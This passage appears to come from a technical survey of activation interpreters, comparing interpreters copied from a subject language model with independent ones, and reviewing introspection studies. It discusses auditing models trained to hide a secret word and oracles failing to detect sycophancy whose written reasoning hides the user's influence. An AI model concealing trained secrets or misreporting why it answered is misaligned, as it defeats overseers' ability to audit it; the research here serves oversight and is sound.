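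Because each proposal is checked on the subject model, a wrong proposal can't pass just because it fits what the decoder has learned. In the GPT-2 XL study, an average of only 36.0% of samples fell within the threshold used to monitor training, but the researchers could identify the rest and set them aside. The check also exposed a factual error in GPT-2 XL. For one activation that seemed to encode "related to Canada", the set included "York University", which is in Toronto, and excluded "University of York", which is in England, but it also included "U of York". When the researchers prompted GPT-2 XL with "U of York is located in", "Toronto" was among its most likely next words.

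What the decoder has learned still affects which inputs it generates. If it could name only one Canadian university, its samples might suggest that an activation encodes that university when it actually encodes Canada in general. Huang, Panwar and colleagues tested for such gaps in a model that adds three-digit numbers, where they could enumerate all 810,000 inputs. For the eight activations they examined, the decoder gave reasonable probability to every input in the set. No such test is possible for GPT-2 XL. The decoder for that model often produced too few varied samples close to the activation, so the researchers loosened the threshold.

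*KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more clearly independent decoder. Its goal is to find questions that a language model can't answer reliably and generate more like them, so that further training can target gaps in the model's knowledge. The decoder starts from the pretrained T5-base, a Google model with roughly 220 million parameters, and decodes activations from nine open models from other families. Two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them convert the subject's activation at the last token into a form that T5 can use.

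Yin and colleagues train all of T5's weights and the connecting layers together to reconstruct the original text from the activation. Each decoder trains on 200,000 general instructions and 50,000 texts from the question sets under study. Because the subjects have different internal spaces, they train a separate decoder for each pairing of the nine subjects with the three question sets, or 27 decoders in total. Starting from an unrelated model therefore doesn't by itself produce an interpreter that works for several subjects.

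In use, random noise is added to the converted activation so that the decoder writes varied questions. These questions were tested as training data. After training on 5,000 questions it had found difficult, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.96 on a medical question set, measured by overlap with the correct answers. Adding 5,000 decoded questions raised the score to 30.54, while adding 5,000 more real difficult questions raised it to 36.55. The decoded questions may have helped a little, but this test can't show how accurately they reflect the activations, because a plausible medical question could be useful even if T5 supplied most of it.

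Neither decoder could easily solve the Taboo problem. A perfect KA2L-style reconstruction would leave out the secret word, because the word never appears in the conversation. InversionView could reveal the word only if the decoder proposed text about trees that happened to produce a similar activation. Both approaches are better suited to finding what a model has retained from its input than what it has been trained to hide.

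### Passing only a few concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit what reaches the interpreter. An encoder converts each activation $a$ into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses the list to answer questions:

$$a'=W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}a+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder's input doesn't include the question, so it can't select concepts to fit a particular answer.

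This interpreter is a copy of the subject model with an added encoder. The decoder starts with the weights of the subject, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a LoRA adapter. Only the encoder starts from random weights, with each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ scaled to length one and $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ set to the transpose of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$.

The researchers train the encoder and decoder together on web text. They split each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens, and the subject model reads the first two. The encoder receives the activations from the middle stretch, and the decoder learns to predict the last stretch from the encoder's output. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing, so the researchers added a training term that pulls unused directions towards current activations. This kept over 90% of the concepts in use. They then freeze the encoder and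 train the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as marital status.

The bottleneck restricts what the decoder can take from an activation, but the decoder is still a complete language model and can add anything Llama learned in training. In one example, the question is which gender the subject assumes its user to have, and the correct answer is "male". The relevant active concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". To get the answer from these names, a decoder has to use the fact that they are usually men's names, and it could make that inference even if the subject had not.

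An auditor can at least see which active concepts such an answer is based on and check whether any of them concerns gender. A full activation provides no such short list. However, a separate automated process writes the concept descriptions, so they can be wrong too.

Once the encoder had trained on at least 36 million tokens, the decoder answered questions about users as well as a version of LatentQA that received the full activations. Huang, Choi and colleagues report that the bottleneck reduced performance on some more complex tasks. Replacing their encoder with one from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text also gave poor results, so builders can't assume that an existing set of concepts will work.

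The formula does not require a copied decoder. For an interpreter with a width of 8,192, $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ would need 8,192 rows instead of 4,096, and it would act as a projection. The builder would have to train it for the new decoder, but could still inspect the concepts that pass through.

### Sharing one interpreter between subjects

Two methods from 2026 aim to avoid building a new interpreter for every subject. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses one decoder for several subjects, with a separate adapter for each subject and layer. The adapter turns an activation into soft tokens, which are vectors the decoder reads as if they were token embeddings. To add a subject, the builder freezes the decoder, including its learned LoRA changes, and trains only a new adapter.

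The method worked across model families and sizes and was competitive with strong interpreters that read activations from their own model. The tests covered classification, retrieving facts and summarising the gist of a text. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that training the decoder mainly improved how it carried out the task, while the adapter supplied the facts and meaning from the activation. If that holds more widely, a builder can train the decoder once to answer questions and afterwards train only the adapter.

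*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) connects models through a shared space instead of through one particular decoder. Each model has one linear map into the space and another back out, and researchers build tools such as interpreters in the space itself. To add a new model, they train only its pair of maps and leave the existing tools unchanged. They train the maps on unlabelled matched prefixes so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

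The saving from a shared space grows with the number of tools. Connecting five subjects directly to four tools would take 20 projections, while a shared space needs five pairs of maps. But an interpreter can then read only what the maps into that space preserve. Maps trained on ordinary text may work well on common topics but lose something that only one subject represents, such as the effect of an unusual fine-tune. An auditor should test a new connection on a descendant with a known secret before relying on it to find an unknown one.

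Besides reuse, a practical reason to choose an independent interpreter is that it can be smaller than the subject. KA2L's T5 decoder is a small fraction of the size of the models it reads, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports good results from an interpreter built on a 4-billion-parameter model. A small interpreter needs less compute to run over long transcripts. It also takes up less memory if the builder loads it alongside the subject instead of saving activations. At two bytes per number, a million saved activations of width 4,096 take up about 8 gigabytes.

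An auditor may also prefer an interpreter based on a model that people have already tested thoroughly, especially if the subject is new and its aims are in doubt. Such an interpreter can start with none of the subject's weights, but its training still uses the subject's activations, and a projection with a billion parameters can learn a great deal from them. Training the projection on questions and answers might teach it shortcuts that produce the expected answers without translating the activation faithfully. Fitting it on general text and then freezing it would reduce that risk. The auditor would also have to retest the interpreter after training, because trust in the original model doesn't automatically extend to the combination of model and projection.

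## Measuring what a shared starting point gains in accuracy and training data

An independent interpreter has to learn a projection, which takes data, so it should do worse than a copy trained on the same examples. To measure the difference, Li and colleagues trained copies of a subject model, closely related models and unrelated models on the same questions about the subject model, then compared their answers.

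Li and colleagues tested the privileged access hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. This is more demanding than the hypothesis of the same name in the survey by Barez and colleagues, which compares a model interpreting itself with someone observing its behaviour from outside. In Li and colleagues' version, the other model is also trained and receives the same information about the subject. The computations are only loosely the interpreter's "own", because the subject stays fixed while the interpreter is fine-tuned, so the two are no longer identical after training.

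### Three tasks with known answers

For each task, an existing interpretability method supplies the correct answers, and the interpreter learns to predict them.

In feature description, the interpreter receives one direction $v$ from the subject's residual stream and has to describe the inputs that activate it. The training directions are features that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama-3.1-8B. Their labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions that language models wrote from examples of text that activates each feature.

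In activation patching, the interpreter predicts how replacing some of the subject model's activations affects its answer. Suppose the subject reads "Paris is the capital of" and has to choose from a short list of answers. Researchers replace its activations at one token and one block of layers with activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The subject's answer may change from France to Italy or stay the same. The interpreter receives the original text, the location of the replacement and the average of the new activations over the block.

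In input ablation, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The interpreter reads the question and the hint, but receives no activations, and predicts what the subject would answer without the hint.

For patching and ablation, the main measure is exact match. The interpreter must correctly predict both whether the answer changes and what it will be.

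Li and colleagues score feature descriptions in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini, a model from OpenAI, judges how closely a description matches the Neuronpedia label, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the feature will be at each token of a text. The score is the correlation with the true values:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle,\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

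Here $E$ is the description, $\langle h_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle$ measures how strongly $v$ is present at token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a$ is the simulator's prediction. If $v$ responds to trees and the description is "names of trees", the simulator should predict a high value at "oak" and a low one at "the". With the vaguer description "nouns", the simulator would predict high values at many tokens where $v$ is inactive, which would lower the correlation.

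The simulator can also score descriptions of unlabelled vectors. Li and colleagues used it to test the interpreters on two kinds of vector absent from training: whole activations from web text, and differences between the activations of paired sentences.

### How well copies and other models describe features

The table below shows scores, multiplied by 100, with Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model. The last two rows are simpler methods for comparison. Nearest neighbour finds the most similar training feature and repeats its label. SelfIE gives the vector to an untrained copy of the subject at five strengths and keeps the best description, which makes its scores an upper bound.

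| Interpreter's starting model | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA only | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
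| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On held-out features, which resemble the training data, the copy leads Qwen3-8B by only about 6 points. With a fitted projection, the 70-billion-parameter Llama comes within about 2 points of the copy on the judge's score and matches it on the simulator's score. An independent interpreter with enough labelled examples can therefore do nearly as well as a copy on the kind of question it was trained on.

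The gap is much larger on whole activations, where the copy scores 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scores 21.1. The two methods that train no interpreter also beat Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70-billion-parameter model. Training evidently taught the unrelated models to translate features, but much of this skill didn't carry over to activations, which combine many features. SelfIE's score of 43.3 suggests that the copy's later layers could already use such vectors before training.

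Auditors usually have whole activations to read, so this is the more relevant comparison. But it probably exaggerates the disadvantage of independent interpreters, because Li and colleagues trained theirs on isolated features. Activation oracles train on whole activations from the start, and an independent interpreter trained that way might do much better. Li and colleagues' fitted projection gives some support for this. Fitting it to whole activations from web text raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. But part of that rise may be due to the handicap of the random projection, which LoRA training could barely change.

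Differences of a point or two on the judge's scale mean little. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and attributed only about 27% of them to interpreter error. In about 43%, the label itself was wrong or ambiguous, and most of the others involved rarely active features or a mistake by the judge. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than", but its official label is about technical terms for computation. The interpreter correctly said that the feature responds to phrases indicating a contrast, and it scored zero. On the simulator's measure, the copy's descriptions scored slightly higher than the official labels, at 45.1 against 43.3. Label and judge errors affect every interpreter, so they are unlikely to explain the large gaps.

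### How much training data a copy saves

Li and colleagues also trained interpreters on smaller samples of the labelled features. The smallest sample that they report in detail has 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score with this sample, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%. Multiplying each method's share by its final score gives these approximate results:

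| Measure | Copy, 0.8% of data | Qwen3-8B, 0.8% of data | Nearest neighbour, 0.8% of data | SelfIE, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features, judge | 54 | 25 | 32 | 40 |
| Held-out features, simulator | 36 | 10 | 19 | 36 |
| Whole activations | 44 | 10 | 21 | 43 |
| Activation differences | 26 | 8 | 14 | 21 |

With 0.8% of the data, the copy does about as well as nearest neighbour does with all of it. From this, Li and colleagues estimate that training a copy is about a hundred times more sample-efficient than nearest neighbour. With the same 0.8%, Qwen3-8B does worse than both simpler methods on every measure.

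The last column suggests why the copy has an advantage. On whole activations, the lightly trained copy scores about the same as the best of five attempts by an untrained copy. Its clearest gain is on the judge's measure, which rewards descriptions that resemble Neuronpedia labels. The first thousand examples per layer may therefore mainly teach a copy to phrase what it can already read from activations, while Qwen3-8B must also learn to read them.

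Qwen3-8B's slow start is partly due to its random projection. The matrix for each layer has about 16.8 million numbers, and 1,024 labelled features are very few to train it on. Li and colleagues don't show how many labels an independent interpreter would need if it started with a fitted projection. Copying the subject model probably saves less training data than the comparison with Qwen3-8B suggests.

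The value of needing less training data also depends on how much computation it takes to produce the answers. Labelling features takes a lot, because a language model has to examine many passages for each one. Most of an activation oracle's training examples are exercises in predicting neighbouring text, which take almost no computation to produce. A builder who relies on such examples can more easily produce the extra data that an independent interpreter needs.

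### Close relatives do as well as the subject itself

The results in the feature table don't support the privileged access hypothesis as Li and colleagues word it. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the subject, Llama-3.1-8B, but it describes the subject's features as well as the subject itself does. It scores 77.0 against 76.2 on the judge's scale and 49.3 against 49.7 on whole activations, and these differences are too small to matter.

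Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same architecture and very similar training, although Llama-3.1-8B was also trained on longer texts and more languages. Their activations point in nearly the same directions, which suggests that Llama-3.1-8B was trained starting from the weights of Llama-3-8B, or that both were trained from the same earlier model.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the subject. On the judge's scale, the scores were:

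| Interpreter's starting model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (the subject) | 43.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | 33.1 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 24.1 |

For Gemma, the instruction-tuned relative beat the subject by almost 14 points. This result is a clear exception to the claim in Li and colleagues' introduction that a subject explains itself better than other models do, even larger or instruction-tuned ones. They suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning matter more than the slight loss of alignment with the subject's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning had little effect on the judge's score and lowered the other three scores.

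Similar representations therefore seem to matter more than identical weights. Li and colleagues also found that interpreters generally gave better descriptions when their activations were more similar to the subject's. They measured similarity by the dot product and by whether the subject's features become active at the same tokens in both models. On the second measure, Llama-3-8B scored 93.66%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 88.63%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with its fitted projection 54.25%, and Qwen3-8B 0.10%.

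The plots compare only a few models, however, and the similarity figures weren't all measured the same way. The larger Llama's figure uses the subject's directions after translation, while Qwen3-8B's uses the raw directions. Qwen3-8B could therefore represent much the same information along different directions and still have a similarity near zero. Its score of 70.3 on held-out features shows that a projection can recover much of the correspondence between it and the subject.

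The models that most resemble the subject in this experiment share both its directions and most of its knowledge, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It would help to add a twin of the subject, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The twin would know nearly the same things but represent them along different directions. If the twin needed a projection but matched a copy once it had one, shared knowledge would explain most of a copy's remaining advantage. If it did no better than Qwen3-8B, shared directions would be the better explanation.

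An interpreter can start from the weights of a model closely related to the subject with little or no loss of accuracy. This supports Karvonen and colleagues' decision to read their Taboo models with an oracle built from the original Gemma-2-9B-IT. If the subject is a pretrained model that has never learned to answer questions, a related instruction-tuned model may be a better starting point than a copy of the subject.

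### When a copy can run the subject's computation

For patching and input ablation, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. The exact-match scores are:

| Subject model | Interpreter's starting model | Patching | Patching, without the activation | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | not reported | 58.1 |
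| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | not reported | 56.7 |

Training was necessary in every case, since untrained models scored below 10 on both tasks.

Each model explains itself best, and testing both directions rules out the simplest alternative explanation. If Qwen3-8B were just the better interpreter, it would also beat Llama-3.1-8B at explaining Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose that self-explanation adds $s$ points and that Qwen3-8B is better than Llama-3.1-8B by $g$ points whatever the subject. For input ablation, the two gaps are then

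$$s+g = 83.4-58.1 = 25.3, \qquad s-g = 63.8-56.7 = 7.1$$

This gives $s = 16.2$ and $g = 9.1$. The same calculation for patching gives $s = 8.4$ and $g = 1.5$. These estimates are rough, particularly for input ablation, where Li and colleagues used a different hint for each subject. But they suggest that about a third of the 25-point gap for Qwen3-8B reflects general ability.

The remaining advantage in input ablation can't come from reading activations, because the interpreter receives none. To get an exact match, it has to give the subject's answer to the question without the hint, whether or not removing the hint changes that answer. A copy can find that answer by answering the question itself, because its weights still carry out nearly the same computation as the subject's, whereas an unrelated model has to learn which questions the subject gets wrong and what it answers instead.

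This source of advantage also affects patching. When Li and colleagues removed the activation from the prompt and retrained the copy of Qwen3-8B, its score fell from 64.0 to 59.9, still above Llama-3.1-8B's 54.1 with the activation. In the same test with Llama-3.1-8B as the subject, the copy scored 45.2 without the activation, and Qwen3-8B scored 41.7 with it. In both cases, the copy kept more than half of its lead when it had only text to work from. Li and colleagues don't report the unrelated model's score without the activation, so we can't tell how much the activation helped it.

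A shared starting point therefore helps in two ways. The interpreter can read the subject's directions without a learned translation, which feature description requires. It can also repeat the subject's computation on text, which accounts for the advantage in input ablation and probably much of the advantage in patching.

Repeating the subject's computation is of limited use to an auditor, who can delete the hint and run the subject again. It can also make an activation interpreter look better than it is, because a correct answer may come from the interpreter's own processing of the prompt. For example, an interpreter that starts from the "tree" model might give the secret word after reading only the text of a Taboo conversation. One that starts from Gemma-2-9B-IT has no secret word, so it would have to get the word from the activation or guess. Feature description largely avoids this problem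 because the interpreter receives only a vector and a layer number.

### Whether models know themselves better from text alone

Several studies have tested models' self-knowledge without providing activations as input. They are relevant to interpreters because they measure how much a model's own weights help it predict or explain its behaviour.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers. Typically, the model is given a prompt and must predict the second character of its response, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option, without writing out any reasoning first. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

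Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, as GPT-4o's accuracy hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Within a single pass, the model would compute its answer and then extract that answer's second character. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common response when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character of a story. Such outputs are too long to compute in one pass. Self-simulation also resembles what a copy of the subject model can do in Li and colleagues' input ablation task.

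The advantage was absent in a case that matters more for oversight. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer under prompts such as "Are you sure?" Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. Llama's tendency to change its answer may follow patterns that another model can learn equally well from examples.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dispute the conclusion that models have special access to themselves. They point out that Binder and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways, so a model might predict itself better just because it resembles itself more than the other model does. A fair test would compare two nearly identical models.

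Their own test covers 21 open models and uses no fine-tuning. For a pair of sentences, $\Delta\mathrm{Direct}$ is the difference between the log probabilities that a model assigns to them, which reflects its actual preference. $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$ is the preference that the model expresses when someone asks which sentence is better English. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, Song and colleagues compute the correlation over all the items:

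$$r_{AB} = \mathrm{corr}\left(\Delta\mathrm{Meta}_A,\ \Delta\mathrm{Direct}_B\right)$$

If $A$ has special access to its own preferences, $r_{AA}$ should be higher than $r_{AB}$ even when $B$ is almost the same model. The comparison includes versions of OLMo-2, an open model, that differ only in their random starting weights. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a version with different starting weights, or those of its base or instruction-tuned counterpart. $r_{AB}$ was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave similar results.

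The grammar experiment might miss a small effect of self-knowledge, because all its correlations were weak, never above 0.25 even within one model. The models also had no training in reporting on themselves, and Binder and colleagues found that most untrained models predicted their own responses no better than always guessing the most common one. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether self-knowledge appears without training, while someone building an interpreter wants to know whether training works better when it starts from a copy of the subject model. Li and colleagues' results are closer to that question, and they also found no advantage for a copy over a closely related model.

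One of Binder and colleagues' experiments compares a model with a near relative. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved on other prompts too. This training included no questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-simulation would produce this result, because changing the weights would also change the behaviour the model simulates. The result suggests that having exactly the subject's weights helps a model predict behaviour that distinguishes the subject from its relatives. An activation interpreter needs this less, since the activation may already contain what is different about the subject.

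More recently, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without special training on a set of tests called *Introspect-Bench*. Their paper, *Me, Myself, and π*, reports that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one of the four tasks, a model predicts which word will come at a given position in its own response. In another, it writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of it has to guess the word. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clue task, so that task does little to distinguish them. Naphade and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models, so their result is open to the objection that Song and colleagues raised against Binder and colleagues.

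*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a further control, which tests whether a model could have succeeded using the input alone. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models seemed to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings, and these did as well as the models or better, so the apparent self-knowledge required nothing beyond the text. When the labels were instead based on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states that didn't track the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

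Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they don't consider it introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent facts about its own internal states. Someone building an interpreter can set that dispute aside, because the interpreter only has to answer questions about the subject model accurately. The control with input-only classifiers is still useful for any test in which the interpreter also sees text.

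Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested free-form explanations. A model reads a short profile, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and gives an answer with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

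$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For Qwen3-32B, the predictor's accuracy was 71.18% without explanations, and explanations raised it by 10.27 percentage points. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is therefore $10.27/28.82$, or 35.6%.

To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Some of this advantage may come from the model's written reasoning, which it has access to when it explains its answer and the other models don't. The Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points, the smallest of the five.

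Explanations from models in other families gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the models' own, even though each replacement model was only explaining why it had given the same answer itself. Most of what made the explanations useful was therefore common to models that agreed on the answer. Mayne and colleagues did not test replacements from the same family, whose explanations might have been just as good as the model's own.

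## Checking whether the interpreter reads the activation or answers from its own knowledge

A correct answer from an interpreter may be only a guess, and this is harder to notice in a copy of the subject model than in an unrelated model.

### Confabulation as a prior that outweighs the evidence

An interpreter's answer combines a prior, which is what it would guess from the question alone, with evidence from the activation. For two possible answers $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an ideal reader would assign:

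$$\frac{p(a\mid q,h)}{p(b\mid q,h)}=\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p(b\mid q)}\times\frac{p(h\mid a,q)}{p(h\mid b,q)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second measures how much better the activation fits $a$ than $b$. A trained interpreter follows this rule only roughly, but the rule helps explain many of its errors.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the subject on a biography of an invented person, Alice Rossi, who comes from Canada. An auditor asks the interpreter which country the subject associates with her. Because Rossi is an Italian surname, the interpreter's prior odds are 12 to 1 for Italy over Canada. The evidence from the activation is 4 to 1 for Canada. The combined odds are still 3 to 1 for Italy, so the interpreter will usually answer "Italy".

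A copy can often guess correctly what the subject has stored without reading the activation, because both have learned the same facts and the same mistakes. Suppose the subject learned in pretraining that a bridge opened in 1932, when it really opened in 1934. If an auditor asks which year the subject has stored, a copy that answers from its own knowledge will tend to say 1932, which is correct and so looks like a successful reading. An independent interpreter that learned the true date and answers the same way will say 1934, and anyone who compares this with the subject's own answer will see the error.

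The following table uses invented numbers for 100 questions about what a subject has stored.

| Interpreter | Right with the activation | Right without it | Gain | Gain as a share of questions missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 65 | 60 | 5 | 5 of 40, or 12.5% |
| Independent | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 of 90, or 44% |

The copy scores higher, but the activation adds only 5 points to its score, compared with 40 for the independent interpreter. The last column accounts for the copy having less room to improve.

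For more questions of the same kind, the copy would still be the better choice. But auditors mostly want to find cases where the subject differs from what they expect. Suppose both interpreters' guesses were wrong on another 100 questions, and the activation corrected the same share of wrong guesses as before. The copy would then get about 12 right and the independent interpreter about 44.

The gain can differ from the number of answers an interpreter reads from the activation. A gain of 5 could come from 15 corrected answers and 10 spoiled ones. The copy might also have read the answer correctly in many of the 60 cases where it could have guessed it. Removing the activation can't reveal this, because the copy gives the same answer whether it reads or guesses. To tell reading from guessing in these cases, an auditor needs a subject model that has learned something the interpreter would not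 guess.

### Subjects and interpreters that know different things

Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created such subjects in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They first checked whether benchmarks from earlier work require activations. These benchmarks ask for facts such as a country's currency. The subject reads a text that names the country, and the interpreter has to give the currency from the subject's activations.

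The researchers tested two kinds of interpreter copied from the subject model: Patchscopes, which needs no training, and an interpreter trained with the LatentQA method. They also gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the LatentQA interpreter and the text-only model both averaged 64% across six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text-only model scored 68% and the LatentQA interpreter 61%. Such a benchmark can show that activations preserve what the subject model read, but not that an interpreter reports anything the subject model added.

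An interpreter could pass these benchmarks by text inversion, which means reconstructing the subject's input from the activations and answering from the reconstructed text. To test this, Millicent Li and colleagues trained Llama to reproduce the input from the layer-15 activations at every token position. The reconstructions were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. An ordinary Llama answering from the reconstructed text averaged 64% again. Reconstructions from single activations scored only between 6 and 13. They often kept the form of a sentence but changed its details, so that a release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003. The experiment shows that text inversion would have been enough when the interpreters received activations from every position, but it doesn't establish that they used it.

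The researchers then fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people and interviews with them. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite sport. In the PersonaQA data set, the attributes match what the person's name suggests. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns them so that names no longer predict them, and in PersonaQA-Fantasy the attributes are invented too. The interpreters had none of this training, so they had to get the facts from the activations or guess. The table shows accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

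| Data set the subject learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA interpreter lost most of its accuracy once names stopped predicting attributes. When it received activations from the subject trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled facts the subject had learned. This is the same error as answering "Italy" for Alice Rossi. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled data, probably by luck. It makes one attempt for each of Llama's 32 layers and is marked correct if any attempt contains the answer, so guesses are more likely to succeed for attributes with few likely values, such as sports.

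These results are good evidence that the interpreters guessed, but they don't show whether better interpreters could have read the facts. The activations came from the first 15 layers, and the subject may retrieve some facts in later layers. In a follow-up with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a linear probe trained on the subject's activations averaged only about 25%, so the facts may have been hard to find. PersonaQA-Fantasy is also an unusually hard test, because the answers are unfamiliar to the interpreter. The secret words in the Taboo models are ordinary words, and Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named some of them although it started from a model that had no secret word. An interpreter can therefore sometimes report a fact that is missing from its own weights, at least when the word is familiar to it and fine-tuning has made that word important to the subject.

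In the follow-up, Millicent Li and colleagues also taught the interpreter the fantasy facts. The LatentQA interpreter's average then rose to 24% on the subject that had learned those facts, but it averaged 27% on an ordinary Llama that had never learned them. Patchscopes scored 35% on the first subject and 37% on the second. The scores did not depend on whether the subject knew the answer. Some of the correct answers may come from knowing the short list of possible values, without knowing which value belongs to which person.

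An interpreter that starts as a copy of the subject could answer questions about the subject's fine-tuning from its own knowledge. A correct report about the fine-tuning is therefore much stronger evidence that the interpreter is reading the activation if it started from the model as it was before that fine-tuning.

### Activation oracles on safety-relevant tasks

Activation oracles have broader training than the LatentQA interpreters in those experiments. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on questions unlike those in their training. On three tasks where text inversion can't help, the oracles performed at or near chance.

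In one task, the oracle has to predict the subject's answer to an arithmetic problem from activations saved before the subject has written any of the answer. The oracle gave the same few numbers for every problem, always including "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8,369 or 138. Its predictions evidently came mostly from its prior, although the subject may not have finished computing the answer at the positions the oracle received.

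Another task is to detect sycophancy, here meaning that the subject changes its answer to match a preference the user has hinted at. The researchers chose cases where the subject's written reasoning defends the new answer and never mentions the user. They asked the oracle questions such as whether the user had influenced the answer, and it could not reliably distinguish these cases from ordinary ones. When it received activations from the whole response, its AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one) was 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test had only 20 prompts, so even this small advantage is uncertain.

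In the remaining task, the subject works on a puzzle that may lack a necessary fact. For example, one version of a problem gives the length and width of a swimming pool, and another gives only its area. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fit both versions, and gave the oracle activations from the same phrase in each context. The oracle classified both contexts the same way in 53 of the 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact. Some of the failures may have a different cause, because a subject that hasn't detected a gap may not represent it.

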